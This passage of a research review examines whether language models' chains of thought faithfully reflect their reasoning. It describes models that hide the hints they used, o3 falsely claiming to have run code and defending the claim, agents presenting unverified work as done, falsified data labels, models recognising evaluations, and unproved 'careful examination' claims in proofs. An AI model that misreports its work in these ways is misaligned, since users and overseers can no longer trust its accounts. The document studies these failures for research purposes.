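This choice can change the results completely. In Young's study, a keyword search followed by a panel of three judges found acknowledgements of the professor's opinion in 97.3% of cases, which made it the most acknowledged hint. Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 53.9%, which made it one of the least. The search accepted any text containing a phrase such as "professor believes", while Sonnet looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares classifiers using Cohen's kappa:

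κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means two classifiers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. For the professor's opinion, kappa was as low as 0.06.

A stricter judge can change how models rank as well as lower their rates. In Young's figures, Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the keyword search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that rewording the judge's instructions affected all the models similarly, which suggests that a stricter judge would lower every model's rate by about the same amount and leave comparisons between models intact.

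A judge can also be bad at the task. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked a small model's judgments against their own labels. The two agreed 80% of the time, but acknowledgements were rare in the data, so a judge could score well by almost always answering no. The small model found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of those it reported were real.

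### The reasoning and the answer text

In the insulin case, R1 mentions the grading code in its reasoning but not in its answer. The answer recommends a guardian because the patient has no family and the decision is so serious. A user who reads only the answer sees these reasons in place of the grading code that R1 had just been discussing.

This pattern is common. Using keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. The gap was largest for models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. For R1 the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then compared the two texts case by case, for 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer:

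| Where the keywords appear | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Keywords are a crude measure because the lists include words like "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily occur in a science question that has nothing to do with a hint. The reasoning is also usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain one of these words by chance. That could inflate the gap, but it can hardly explain why GPT-OSS-120B's answers contain no keywords at all.

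Young suggests that training which rewards only correct answers may teach models to leave a suspicious-looking hint out of the visible text. Models may also omit the hint because the answer is meant to solve the user's problem, and most users did not ask what influenced it. An answer that gives only a letter and a fact doesn't claim to describe the model's reasoning. The omission is harder to excuse when the answer gives reasons for the choice, as R1's did. Someone checking for hints would miss most of them by reading only the answers, and for many commercial models the full reasoning isn't available.

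### When the hint is right

The studies so far used hints that were all or mostly wrong, because wrong hints make a change in the model's answer easy to see. A model that follows a wrong hint usually gives a wrong answer, but hints in ordinary use, such as a user's guess or a solution left in a file, are often right. A model that follows a right hint gives the right answer, and outcome training would reward it in full.

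Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 short puzzles about the order of several objects, such as birds on a branch. Without hints, R1 solved all but one. They then added a developer's note giving (A) as the correct answer, which was true for 146 of the puzzles and false for 299. R1 mentioned the note on 283 of the 299 puzzles where the note was wrong (94.6%) and on two of the 146 where it was right (1.4%). With a weaker hint, in which the user said "I think the answer is (A)" and asked for R1's opinion, R1 mentioned the hint on 29.8% of the puzzles where the hint was wrong and 4% of those where it was right.

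These figures count every response, including those in which the hint changed nothing, so they are not acknowledgement rates in the usual sense. R1 could solve the puzzles by itself, so there were almost no wrong answers for a correct hint to fix. R1 may not have mentioned the hint because it didn't use it. Cornish and Rogers reply that ignoring a hint is also a choice, and that a faithful account would report it. But a faithful account only has to include the important causes of an answer.

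Their better evidence is that the right hint changed how often R1 rechecked its work, though not its answer. After solving a puzzle, R1 often double-checks its solution or looks for another arrangement that fits the clues. In puzzles whose answer was (A), it did this 62.3% of the time without a hint and 45.2% of the time with the developer's correct note, a drop that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01 after correcting for multiple tests). When the note was wrong, R1 rechecked in 99.7% of cases. The measure relies on phrases such as "double-check" and "alternatively", so it shows how often R1 wrote about checking. Even so, the note must have affected R1 in many of the cases where R1 never mentioned it.

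So R1 left out a reason it checked less. It would almost certainly have answered (A) anyway, which makes this a milder omission than leaving out the source of an answer. It could still mislead someone who assumes a problem was easy because the solution is short and contains no second thoughts.

Wrong hints conflict with the model's own solution, which probably explains much of why the reasoning mentions them more often than right hints. In one response, R1 worked out that the answer was (B) and noticed that the hint gave (A). It tried to reconcile the two by counting positions from the other end, and finally answered (A) with a caveat. A model can hardly do this without mentioning the hint. If the hint agrees with the solution, there is nothing to reconcile, and the reasoning can go from the clues to the answer without mentioning the hint.

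The 2026 replication tested correct hints on questions that a model had got wrong without a hint, so the hint could change the answer. All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This goes further than the puzzle experiment, because in many of these cases the hint must have supplied the answer. The size of the gap is uncertain for several reasons.

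The samples are small because good models get few of these questions wrong. Most models had between 14 and 63 usable questions from MMLU and between 11 and 83 from GPQA. Each question appeared with all six hints, so the results for one question are not independent. If a model changes its answer on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint on 12, its rate of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points even if the cases are independent. Sampling error makes the gap for any one model unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain thirty gaps in the same direction. But a bias that affects all the models could explain them, since the models had the same questions, hints and judge.

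One such bias comes from questions that a model would have answered correctly on a second attempt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 retried the questions it had got wrong, without a hint, it answered about 15% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered about 31% correctly. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong. Given a correct hint, it answers 50 of them correctly and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those (40%). If it would have solved 15 of the 50 anyway, the hint caused only 35 of the changes, and the acknowledgment rate among those could be as high as 57%. Anthropic's correction for chance does not fix this, because it assumes that changes the hint didn't cause are spread evenly over the options, but a model that reconsiders a wrong answer is especially likely to choose the right one.

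The replication dealt with this by asking each of these questions five times without a hint and dropping every question the model got right even once, which removed about 41% of them. The gap remained in all thirty models, but its median fell to 19 points. The problem is probably not fully solved, because a model that can solve a question one time in ten will still fail all five attempts more often than not.

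Another bias comes from the judge's instructions, which counted a text as acknowledging the hint only if it mentioned the hint and depended on it. Dependence is harder to establish when the hint is right. One question concerned a buyer who had agreed orally to pay $100,000 and then signed a contract for $110,000. A hint in data attached to the question gave the correct answer, that the court would not admit evidence of the oral price. R1 applied the relevant legal rule, reached that answer and added that the data confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus counted this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument seemed sufficient without the hint.

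But the analysis included a question only if the model had answered it differently without the hint, so R1 had presumably got this one wrong without it. A sound argument doesn't show that R1 would have found it unaided, because R1 may have found it by already having the answer from the hint. The judge could not tell this from the text. When the replication counted every text that mentioned the hint, including those that didn't seem to depend on it, the gap again remained in all thirty models, with a median of 21 points.

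These two corrections address different problems, so applying both might reduce the gap further. The researcher who ran the replication is about 85% confident in its basic conclusions, and its rates for closed models are based largely on summaries. The direction of the gap seems well supported, but nobody yet has a reliable figure for its size. The puzzle experiment found a gap in the same direction with another method, by counting explicit mentions without asking a judge whether the answer depended on them.

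When a model follows a correct hint, every step of its solution can be valid, and then a reader can't detect the hint by checking the steps. A wrong hint is easier to detect because the argument has to contain a mistake or an odd change of direction, and the model often mentions the hint at that point.

### Hints as many small nudges

Zaman and Srivastava think that a chain of thought compresses a complicated computation into a short narrative, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but still describe part of the real reasoning. They argue that the obvious explanation for the omission, that the model takes the answer from the hint at once and then invents a justification, is often wrong.

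They tested this mainly on three small models that are not specialised for reasoning, where at least 80% of the texts that followed a hint left it out. For each question they generated 128 responses. If n of them gave the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten texts mention the hint, a random selection of five includes at least one of them 78% of the time. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for Google's gemma-3-4b-it approached 90% with 16 texts. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's data or a black square beside an option, the figure hardly rose with more texts. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the model can report some hints but often doesn't have room to.

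This is weak evidence about any single text. If each text has a fixed chance of mentioning the hint, drawing more texts makes at least one mention more likely. A 15% chance per text gives a 93% chance of a mention in 16 texts, and a 0.5% chance gives 8%, so different base rates alone could produce a steep curve for one hint and a flat one for another. A user normally gets one response, and if it omits the hint, it doesn't help that another would have mentioned it.

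Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint, but that did not mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. They then measured the probability p of the hinted answer, and compared this with the effect of adding only the hint:

effect through the reasoning = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

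direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, it changed the reasoning, and the changed reasoning helped to change the answer. This indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger than the hint's direct effect on the answer. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's data, its effect was mostly direct, as one would expect if the model copied the hinted answer and then justified it. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written with this hint made the hinted answer less likely.

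*Thought Branches* (2025) tracks the hint's effect sentence by sentence. The experimenters cut an unfaithful chain of thought off after each sentence, attached the part before the cut to the question without the hint, and had the model continue from there many times. Over 40 problems, the share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer tended to rise gradually as more of the original chain was included, usually without a jump at any single sentence. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases the model towards the hinted answer at each point, affecting which facts it recalls, how it presents them and whether it reconsiders.

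Small changes of this kind can add up. Suppose a model makes 21 such choices and gives the hinted answer if most of them favour it. If each choice has a 40% chance of favouring that answer, the model gives it 17% of the time. If the hint raises that chance to 50%, the model gives it half the time. The hint has changed only about one choice in ten, and each choice would look ordinary by itself, because the model often makes the same one without a hint.

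R1 and similar models often write "Wait" before reconsidering something. In the *Thought Branches* experiments, the word appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Similarly, R1 did less checking on the puzzles. In both cases, the hint seems to have worked partly by making the model less likely to question a conclusion that matched the hint.

Models may leave out a hint because repeating it doesn't help them answer. A chain of thought mostly contains text that does help, such as an intermediate result or a fact the model will need again. A hint is already in the prompt, so repeating it adds no new information, and outcome training does little to encourage it. Mentioning the hint becomes useful when the model has to justify a change of direction ("Wait, the professor chose B"), which is much more likely when the hint is wrong. This would explain why models acknowledge wrong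 hints more often than right ones, without assuming that they hide anything. It does not explain every result. For example, the low acknowledgement rate for claims about an earlier conversation may have more to do with what training has made models willing to write.

When a hint nudges a model's chain of thought, the chain of thought is unfaithful if the hint was an important cause of the answer and the text leaves it out. The written steps still help produce the answer, so they aren't an explanation invented afterwards. They show the reader part of how the model reached its answer, but not that the hint made those steps more likely than others.

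The influence of a hint is hard to detect by reading the reasoning. In informal tests, researchers gave other models reasoning that a hint had led to a wrong conclusion and asked them to find the flaw. Even leading models often accepted the reasoning, although they could easily answer the same question on their own. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did somewhat better. It could tell hinted from unhinted texts with 65% to 75% accuracy, partly because the hinted ones contained fewer expressions of doubt. That is accurate enough to show a difference across many texts, but not to determine whether a particular answer came from a hint.

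A hint can nudge the model towards a sentence only if the model detects, within a single forward pass and without writing it down, that the sentence leads towards the hinted answer. This is easy when the hint is the letter of an option, but much harder when it takes several steps of working to derive what the hint implies.

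## Calculations and code runs that were reported but never made

When a user suggests the final answer to a calculation, a model that follows the suggestion has to write intermediate steps that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku internally worked backwards from the suggested answer to get one such step, then presented it as the result of an ordinary calculation. They compared this with a prompt where the model did perform the calculation it reported, and another where it apparently performed none. For each of the three prompts they drew an attribution graph, the same kind of partial map of causes they used for 36 + 59.

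### A square root and a cosine

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that the model found the square root of 64, which is 8, and used it to get 0.8. This step of the chain of thought is faithful because the network did the calculation described in the text.

Another problem required cos(23423), which is much harder to find without writing anything down. If the angle is in radians, subtracting 3,727 full turns of 2π leaves 5.568, whose cosine is about 0.755. The subtraction multiplies any error in 2π by 3,727, so 2π must be accurate to about six decimal places to get even two decimal places of the remainder right. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and Lindsey and colleagues saw no evidence of any real calculation in the graph.

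Anthropic adds that its method is incomplete, so it can't rule out a computation that the method failed to show. For example, the model might favor common cosine values. For a random angle, the chance that the cosine lies within c of zero is (2/π) · arcsin(c), so about 29% of cosines are beyond 0.9 in size and only 6% are within 0.1 of zero. A model that used this fact would guess slightly better, but would still be guessing. The claim about the calculator is a fabrication either way, because the model had no calculator. Anthropic calls this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without caring whether what one says is true.

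In the remaining example, the user asked about a problem that involved multiplying the same cosine by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. According to the graph, the model combined the user's 4 with the 5 it was about to multiply by to get 4/5 = 0.8. It gave 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplying that by 5 gave 4.

A calculation like this cannot check the user's answer, because for any suggested answer h, the model can write h/5 as the cosine and then find that 5 × h/5 = h. Anthropic describes the hint as incorrect, and five times the real cosine is about 3.78. With a correct hint, though, the model would presumably have done the same circular calculation and reached the right answer.

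Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "4/5 gives 0.8", or those that make the model output 8, it became less likely to write a number beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also made it less likely to write 0.8. These effects would be expected if the model had obtained the cosine by division.

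They also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, it sometimes second-guessed itself but always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so anyone can repeat it on a commercial model. A suggested answer of 6 would be interesting to try, since to reach it the model would have to claim a cosine of 1.2, which no angle has.

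The two problems show that a reader can learn little from the wording of a step about how the model produced it. The model wrote 0.8 in both, but it got the number by taking a root in one and by dividing the user's answer by 5 in the other. A reader could catch the division by computing the cosine independently, but a reader who can do that needs little help from the model.

The graphs don't explain why the model turned to the user's answer, because the method doesn't trace what causes the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues also chose somewhat artificial prompts and had a clear idea of what they would find. It would be much harder to find an invented step in a long chain of thought without knowing where to look.

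### o3 and the computer it did not have

Claims to have used an outside tool are easier to check, because the experimenters know which tools the model has. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model could not run code in these tests, but it often said it had, and it defended the claim when users challenged it.

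In one conversation, a user asked for a random 512-bit prime number. o3 supplied a number and said it had tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 said it had miscopied the number from another window and that the real prime was lost because it had closed the program. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

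Transluce's researchers first found o3 making false claims about its actions by talking to it themselves. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet hold many more conversations with o3 to look for such claims, and searched the transcripts with software they had built for the purpose. They found similar claims from OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and fewer from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write a chain of thought before they answer. Because the researchers set out to provoke false claims, their results show that the behaviour was easy to produce, but not how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

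In the prime-number case, a guess is very unlikely to be right. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. For 512-bit numbers, that is one in 355, or one in 177 among odd numbers. A model that can't run a primality test could say that it doesn't know whether its number is prime, or give a well-known prime that it remembers. o3 instead gave an untested number along with a description of a test.

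### Why a model would claim to have run code

Transluce proposed several causes, more than one of which may apply. Some apply to language models in general. Models learn to produce plausible text whether or not it is true, and they tend to go along with what a user assumes. For example, a user who asks "How long did the code take to run?" assumes that the code was run.

Another possible cause is that o3 learned to work with tools and then had to work without them. The released version can use Python to analyse data during its reasoning, according to its system card (the safety report OpenAI published with it). During training with tools, a sentence like "I ran this in Python" would often be true, and the model may keep writing it after the tool is removed. This is probably not the full explanation, since o3-mini made similar claims and did not have o3's built-in use of Python.

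Transluce also suggested that outcome training encourages models to guess. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem that it can't solve without a computer. In 15 of them, it admits this and gives no answer. In the other, it guesses correctly but falsely claims to have run a program. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response an advantage of 3.87 and each honest one an advantage of −0.26. The update therefore reinforces the false claim along with the guess. A correct guess without the claim would have earned the same reward, so outcome training favours guessing over admitting that the problem can't be solved, but doesn't by itself favour the claim. Some researchers have tried rewarding admissions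 separately.

The cause most specific to reasoning models is that the chain of thought is missing from later turns. When the user asked o3 a second question, the model received the earlier questions and answers but not its reasoning. Suppose it had been asked for a 154-digit prime and had spent 2,000 tokens trying small divisors before settling on a number. If the user then asks how it found the number, the model's input contains the number and the question but not the divisors it tried. It has to explain its answer without the best record of what it did, and the most plausible explanation is that someone who supplies a prime that long has used a program.

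Haiku did its sum without writing down any work, but o3 had written down at least some of its work and could have given a better explanation by reading it. When the reasoning is discarded, a model can only guess at answers it might have found by rereading what it wrote.

The loss of its earlier reasoning also helps explain why o3 defended itself so elaborately. If the model's first answer says that it ran a program, that claim is the only description of the work left once the reasoning is gone. If the model then continues consistently with the conversation, it will make up the program's running time, the computer it ran on and an innocent reason for any mistake.

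But discarded reasoning can't explain a false claim in the first answer, because the model can still read its reasoning when it writes that answer. Missing information also doesn't force a model to invent something. o3 could have replied that it couldn't run code or see its earlier reasoning. A good test would be to put the missing reasoning back into the conversation and ask the same question again. If the false explanations became much rarer, the missing text was an important cause; otherwise, the model was failing to use information it had.

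Halstead and Westover point to intentional deception in a related case. They gave o3-mini some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They say difficult requests like this frequently reveal intentional deception in the chain of thought. They think the behaviour may result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before answering, though they also suggest other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them. Lack of a record doesn't explain why a model would report completing a task after writing in its reasoning that it couldn't.

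### When the answer is right

Most of the clearest cases involve wrong answers, partly because wrong answers make fabrications easier to notice. Haiku's suggested answer was incorrect, and o3's number was not prime. The user questioned o3's story about the program because the program should have caught that error. If o3 had produced a real prime from memory, its story would have been just as false, but the user would have had much less reason to doubt it.

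A model could give a correct answer while reporting a code run that never happened. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 50 can add them up in its chain of thought and get 328. If its response then describes running a short script, the answer is right but the description of the method is false. A program that checks only whether the answer is 328 will still give full marks.

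The same thing can happen in programming, where it matters more. A model might write correct code and report that it ran the tests and they all passed, although it never ran them. Even if the tests pass when someone runs them later, the report was false and could lead the user to skip a needed check. If the model's untested code is correct 90% of the time and its tested code 99% of the time, a user who believes the report will expect a 1% failure rate when the actual rate is 10%.

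Even when the answer is right, a false claim to have checked it does harm later, when the user relies on a check that the model doesn't perform. Experimenters therefore have to compare the claim with a record of what the model did. They can do this when testing models that use tools, because the software logs each tool call.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, failed 77.8% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra failed 1.6% of the time at the same setting, and between 2.5% and 3.3% when OpenAI instead gave it time budgets ranging from four minutes to a simulated year.

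The size of the improvement depends on the version of the test. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra, but the later percentages imply almost 50 times as often. The test counts a missing admission as a failure even if the answer is right and the model never expressly claimed to have searched. Some failures may therefore be omissions, in which the model answers from memory without saying so. But a user asking about current events would probably assume that the answer came from a search.

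OpenAI's test of "coding deception" is closer to o3's behaviour. It counts final responses that mislead the user about the work, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, checks or ongoing background work. GPT-5.6 Sol misled users four times as often as Astra and, on an updated version of the test, nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model of Astra's generation. These ratios don't show how common false claims are in practice, because OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit them and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage them.

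False reports can also follow reasoning that looks honest. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, in which a monitor reads only the chain of thought. In the cases the monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned that its tools were unavailable, but often described the failure as temporary, explored workarounds or included a plan to disclose the failure. The final response might still present unverified work as completed. The older GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, which made the deception easier to catch.

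When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its final response, it could still read its own statement that the tools had failed, so a lack of that information can't explain why the response was misleading. This fits poorly with the idea that discarded reasoning is the main problem. Someone checking for false claims also has to compare the reasoning with the answer, since either may look acceptable alone.

Other tests cover variations on the same behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reran the deception tests it had introduced with GPT-5 and added one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", for a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. That test concerns how a model uses a tool it has, so a real tool call in the log doesn't always show that the model behaved honestly. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools) whose download tool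 doesn't work. A deceptive agent invents the contents of the file it was supposed to download instead of reporting the failure, so the user receives a false report and a false document to support it.

Anthropic tests for similar faults. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for "input hallucinations", in which a model claims to have tools it was not given or makes up the content of missing inputs. Anthropic also asks models to summarise the record of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports dishonest-summary rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

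The summary test measures whether a model notices and reports failures in a session record it can see, which is narrower than whether it describes its own method honestly. A model could reach 0% on this test and still invent an explanation for a calculation that left no trace in the text.

To estimate how the models behave in more ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write a new final turn. A monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These flags cover overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but also faults such as ignoring restrictions, so the rate of false claims alone must be lower. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty became less common.

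The developers took these measurements on their own models, which sometimes recognise a test. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness 9.6% of the time that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo's testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo warned that the low rate was not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere, because the model so often suspected a test and the testing period was short.

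## Competition mathematics: right answers reached by undeclared shortcuts

A model can say in a written proof that it has examined every case after trying only one. No record exposes this in the way that a tool log can show that a model never ran the code it says it ran. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such claims in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They planted no hints, so nothing in the prompt pushed the models towards a particular answer.

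### Searching for the unproved step

The problems came from PutnamBench, a public collection. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter out problems whose answers were easy to guess, because a right answer to one of those is poor evidence of a sound method. They gave the remaining 215 to six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of three developers. They kept only the solutions with the right final answer, because it is hard to tell an unfaithful argument from a mistaken one when the answer is wrong.

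Language models then split each solution into steps and marked the ones that the argument relied on. A grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, answered eight yes-or-no questions about a step. Some cover whether the solution needs the step, meaning that it leads to the answer, no later approach replaces it, and the remaining steps don't form a valid argument without it. Others cover whether the step makes an obviously invalid deduction, whether that deduction makes the answer easier to reach, and whether it might just be a reasonable simplification. The last two cover whether the model ever takes the step back or admits that it was invalid. If all eight answers pointed to an undeclared shortcut, one of the researchers reviewed the solution by hand.

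### One example presented as a proof

The first problem of the 2024 Putnam asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c satisfying

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. Its example for n = 1 was a = 3, b = 2, c = 2, which is wrong because the left side is 12 and the right side is 8, though c = 3 would have worked. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2, c = 2, found that the left side is 14, and noted that c² would have to be 3.5. Although it had tried only this one set of numbers for n = 2 and no larger n, it then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards.

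A real proof is short. Suppose there is a solution with n at least 2, and divide out any factor that a, b and c all share. Since 3bⁿ equals 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ, it is even, so b is even. Then 3bⁿ and 4cⁿ are both multiples of 4, so 2aⁿ is too, and a is even. This makes 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ a multiple of 2ⁿ, so cⁿ is a multiple of 2ⁿ⁻². If n is 3 or more, c must also be even, which is impossible because a, b and c no longer share a factor. This is essentially the argument in the Mathematical Association of America's *2024 Putnam Solutions* (2026).

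It fails for n = 2, because 2ⁿ⁻² is then 1. For that case, *Solutions to the 85th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng, 2024) uses remainders after division by 3. The equation makes a² + c² a multiple of 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so a and c must both be multiples of 3. Then 3b² is a multiple of 9, so b is also a multiple of 3, which is again impossible.

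Claude's solution contains none of this. The answer is not hard to guess, since anyone who finds an example for n = 1 but not for n = 2 may suspect that larger exponents don't work either. The solution shows only one example being tried, but a hasty reader may take the "careful examination" to be a proof that the model left out. If no examination took place, the phrase is a fabrication. Qwen 72B similarly reported an answer to a 1963 problem "after testing and verifying", though its text contains no test.

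### How often it happened

| Model | Right answers out of 215 | Right answers with a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 (24.4%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 115 | 1 (0.9%) |

The percentages for the last two models differ from the published ones, 8.7% and 2.4%, which equal 10/115 and 1/41. Arcuschin and colleagues seem to have swapped the two denominators. They also write at one point that the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models were less faithful than the ordinary ones, but by their own counts the reasoning model took fewer undeclared shortcuts in all three pairs. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude without its reasoning mode runs from 10% to 29%.

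The grader needed the human review. It flagged 73 of 2,817 steps (2.6%) as shortcuts in genuine solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It had flagged 5.9% of Qwen 72B's steps, so a large part of what it flags may be sound mathematics written tersely. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, later repeated the grading and agreed with the first grader on 98.3% of steps. Much of that agreement is unsurprising, because the great majority of steps are unremarkable and any two graders would agree on them. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9.9% of R1's right answers and 34.8% of those from Claude without its reasoning mode, apparently before any human review. Reasoning models still did better in every pair, but the absolute rates depend heavily on one person's judgement of what counts as a shortcut.

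Memorised answers could explain some of these cases, because old Putnam problems and their solutions are widely available. To test this, the researchers used ten problems from the December 2024 exam, whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised because it took place after their stated training cutoffs. Claude still flagged 17 shortcuts in its own solutions, and the human reviewer confirmed 14. Memory may play a role in other cases. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that reach a right answer without deriving it, and links them to answers the model can recall directly. The link is only a correlation, since a problem may also be easy to guess.

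Shortcuts also recurred on the same problems. The researchers generated two new solutions to each of the 13 problems on which Claude had used a shortcut. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only five of those reached the right answer. Eight of the nine solutions without a shortcut were correct. Outcome training on these 26 attempts would on average have discouraged shortcuts, but it would have reinforced the five that reached the right answer as strongly as sound solutions. Shortcuts are probably also more common than the table shows, because the main count leaves out wrong answers, and most of the shortcuts here led to one.

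### Yes to both questions

In another test, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the order reversed. When the question was about the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, answered yes to one version in all 25 attempts and yes to the reverse in 23 of 25. It supported these answers by giving different dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran*, whose release date it had not learned. The researchers think that models tend to answer yes or no to certain kinds of question and then produce facts to fit. They could partly predict this tendency from the model's internal state before it began to reason.

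Rewording a question might also change which facts the model recalls, in which case its reasoning would be inconsistent but could still be faithful. Some contradictions are simple mistakes. In 84% of the pairs that the researchers examined from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode, the model reasoned the same way both times but failed to reverse its final yes-or-no answer.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the headline results, from 7,400 pairs of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers in 16.3% of pairs and R1 in 5.3%. In later tables, based on about 4,800 pairs, those rates fall to 0.9% and 0.2%, though the older GPT-4o-mini still reaches 13.7%. The researchers had noticed that many contradictory pairs were ambiguous, and removing ambiguous questions probably explains much of the drop.

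### Errors that disappear

In the triangle problem, a model writes that the longest side is 16, but later adds 13 instead and reaches the correct answer without acknowledging the error. This fault is called silent correction. Because the two steps contradict each other, a reader can find it without access to the model's internals.

GPT-4o did this in a problem about a man who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. It called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, and it reached the right total. It may have miswritten the first equation while already using the right relationship.

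Barez and colleagues describe such errors as frequent in mathematics problems with several steps, and cite Arcuschin and colleagues for this. In that study, however, five ordinary models silently corrected errors in at most 0.12% of their right answers on school word problems and about 2% on harder ones. The researchers list this as a negative result, because memorised answers could explain every case they found. Some of their examples aren't errors. In one problem, a banana costs the difference between two prices, 30 and 90. DeepSeek V3 subtracts 90 from 30, says openly that a price cannot be negative, and continues with 60, which is the correct difference.

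Silent correction is much more common when experimenters plant the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts mistakes into the reasoning of three smaller versions of R1 (8 to 32 billion parameters). On school word problems, these models gave the right answer without correcting the mistake in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake silently in about 20% of cases. The model may have detected the mistake and compensated for it, or ignored the damaged text and solved the problem again while writing its answer. Either way, the text no longer describes how the model reached its answer. Whether answers depend on the written reasoning at all varies with the difficulty of the problem.

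### A different meaning of "faithful"

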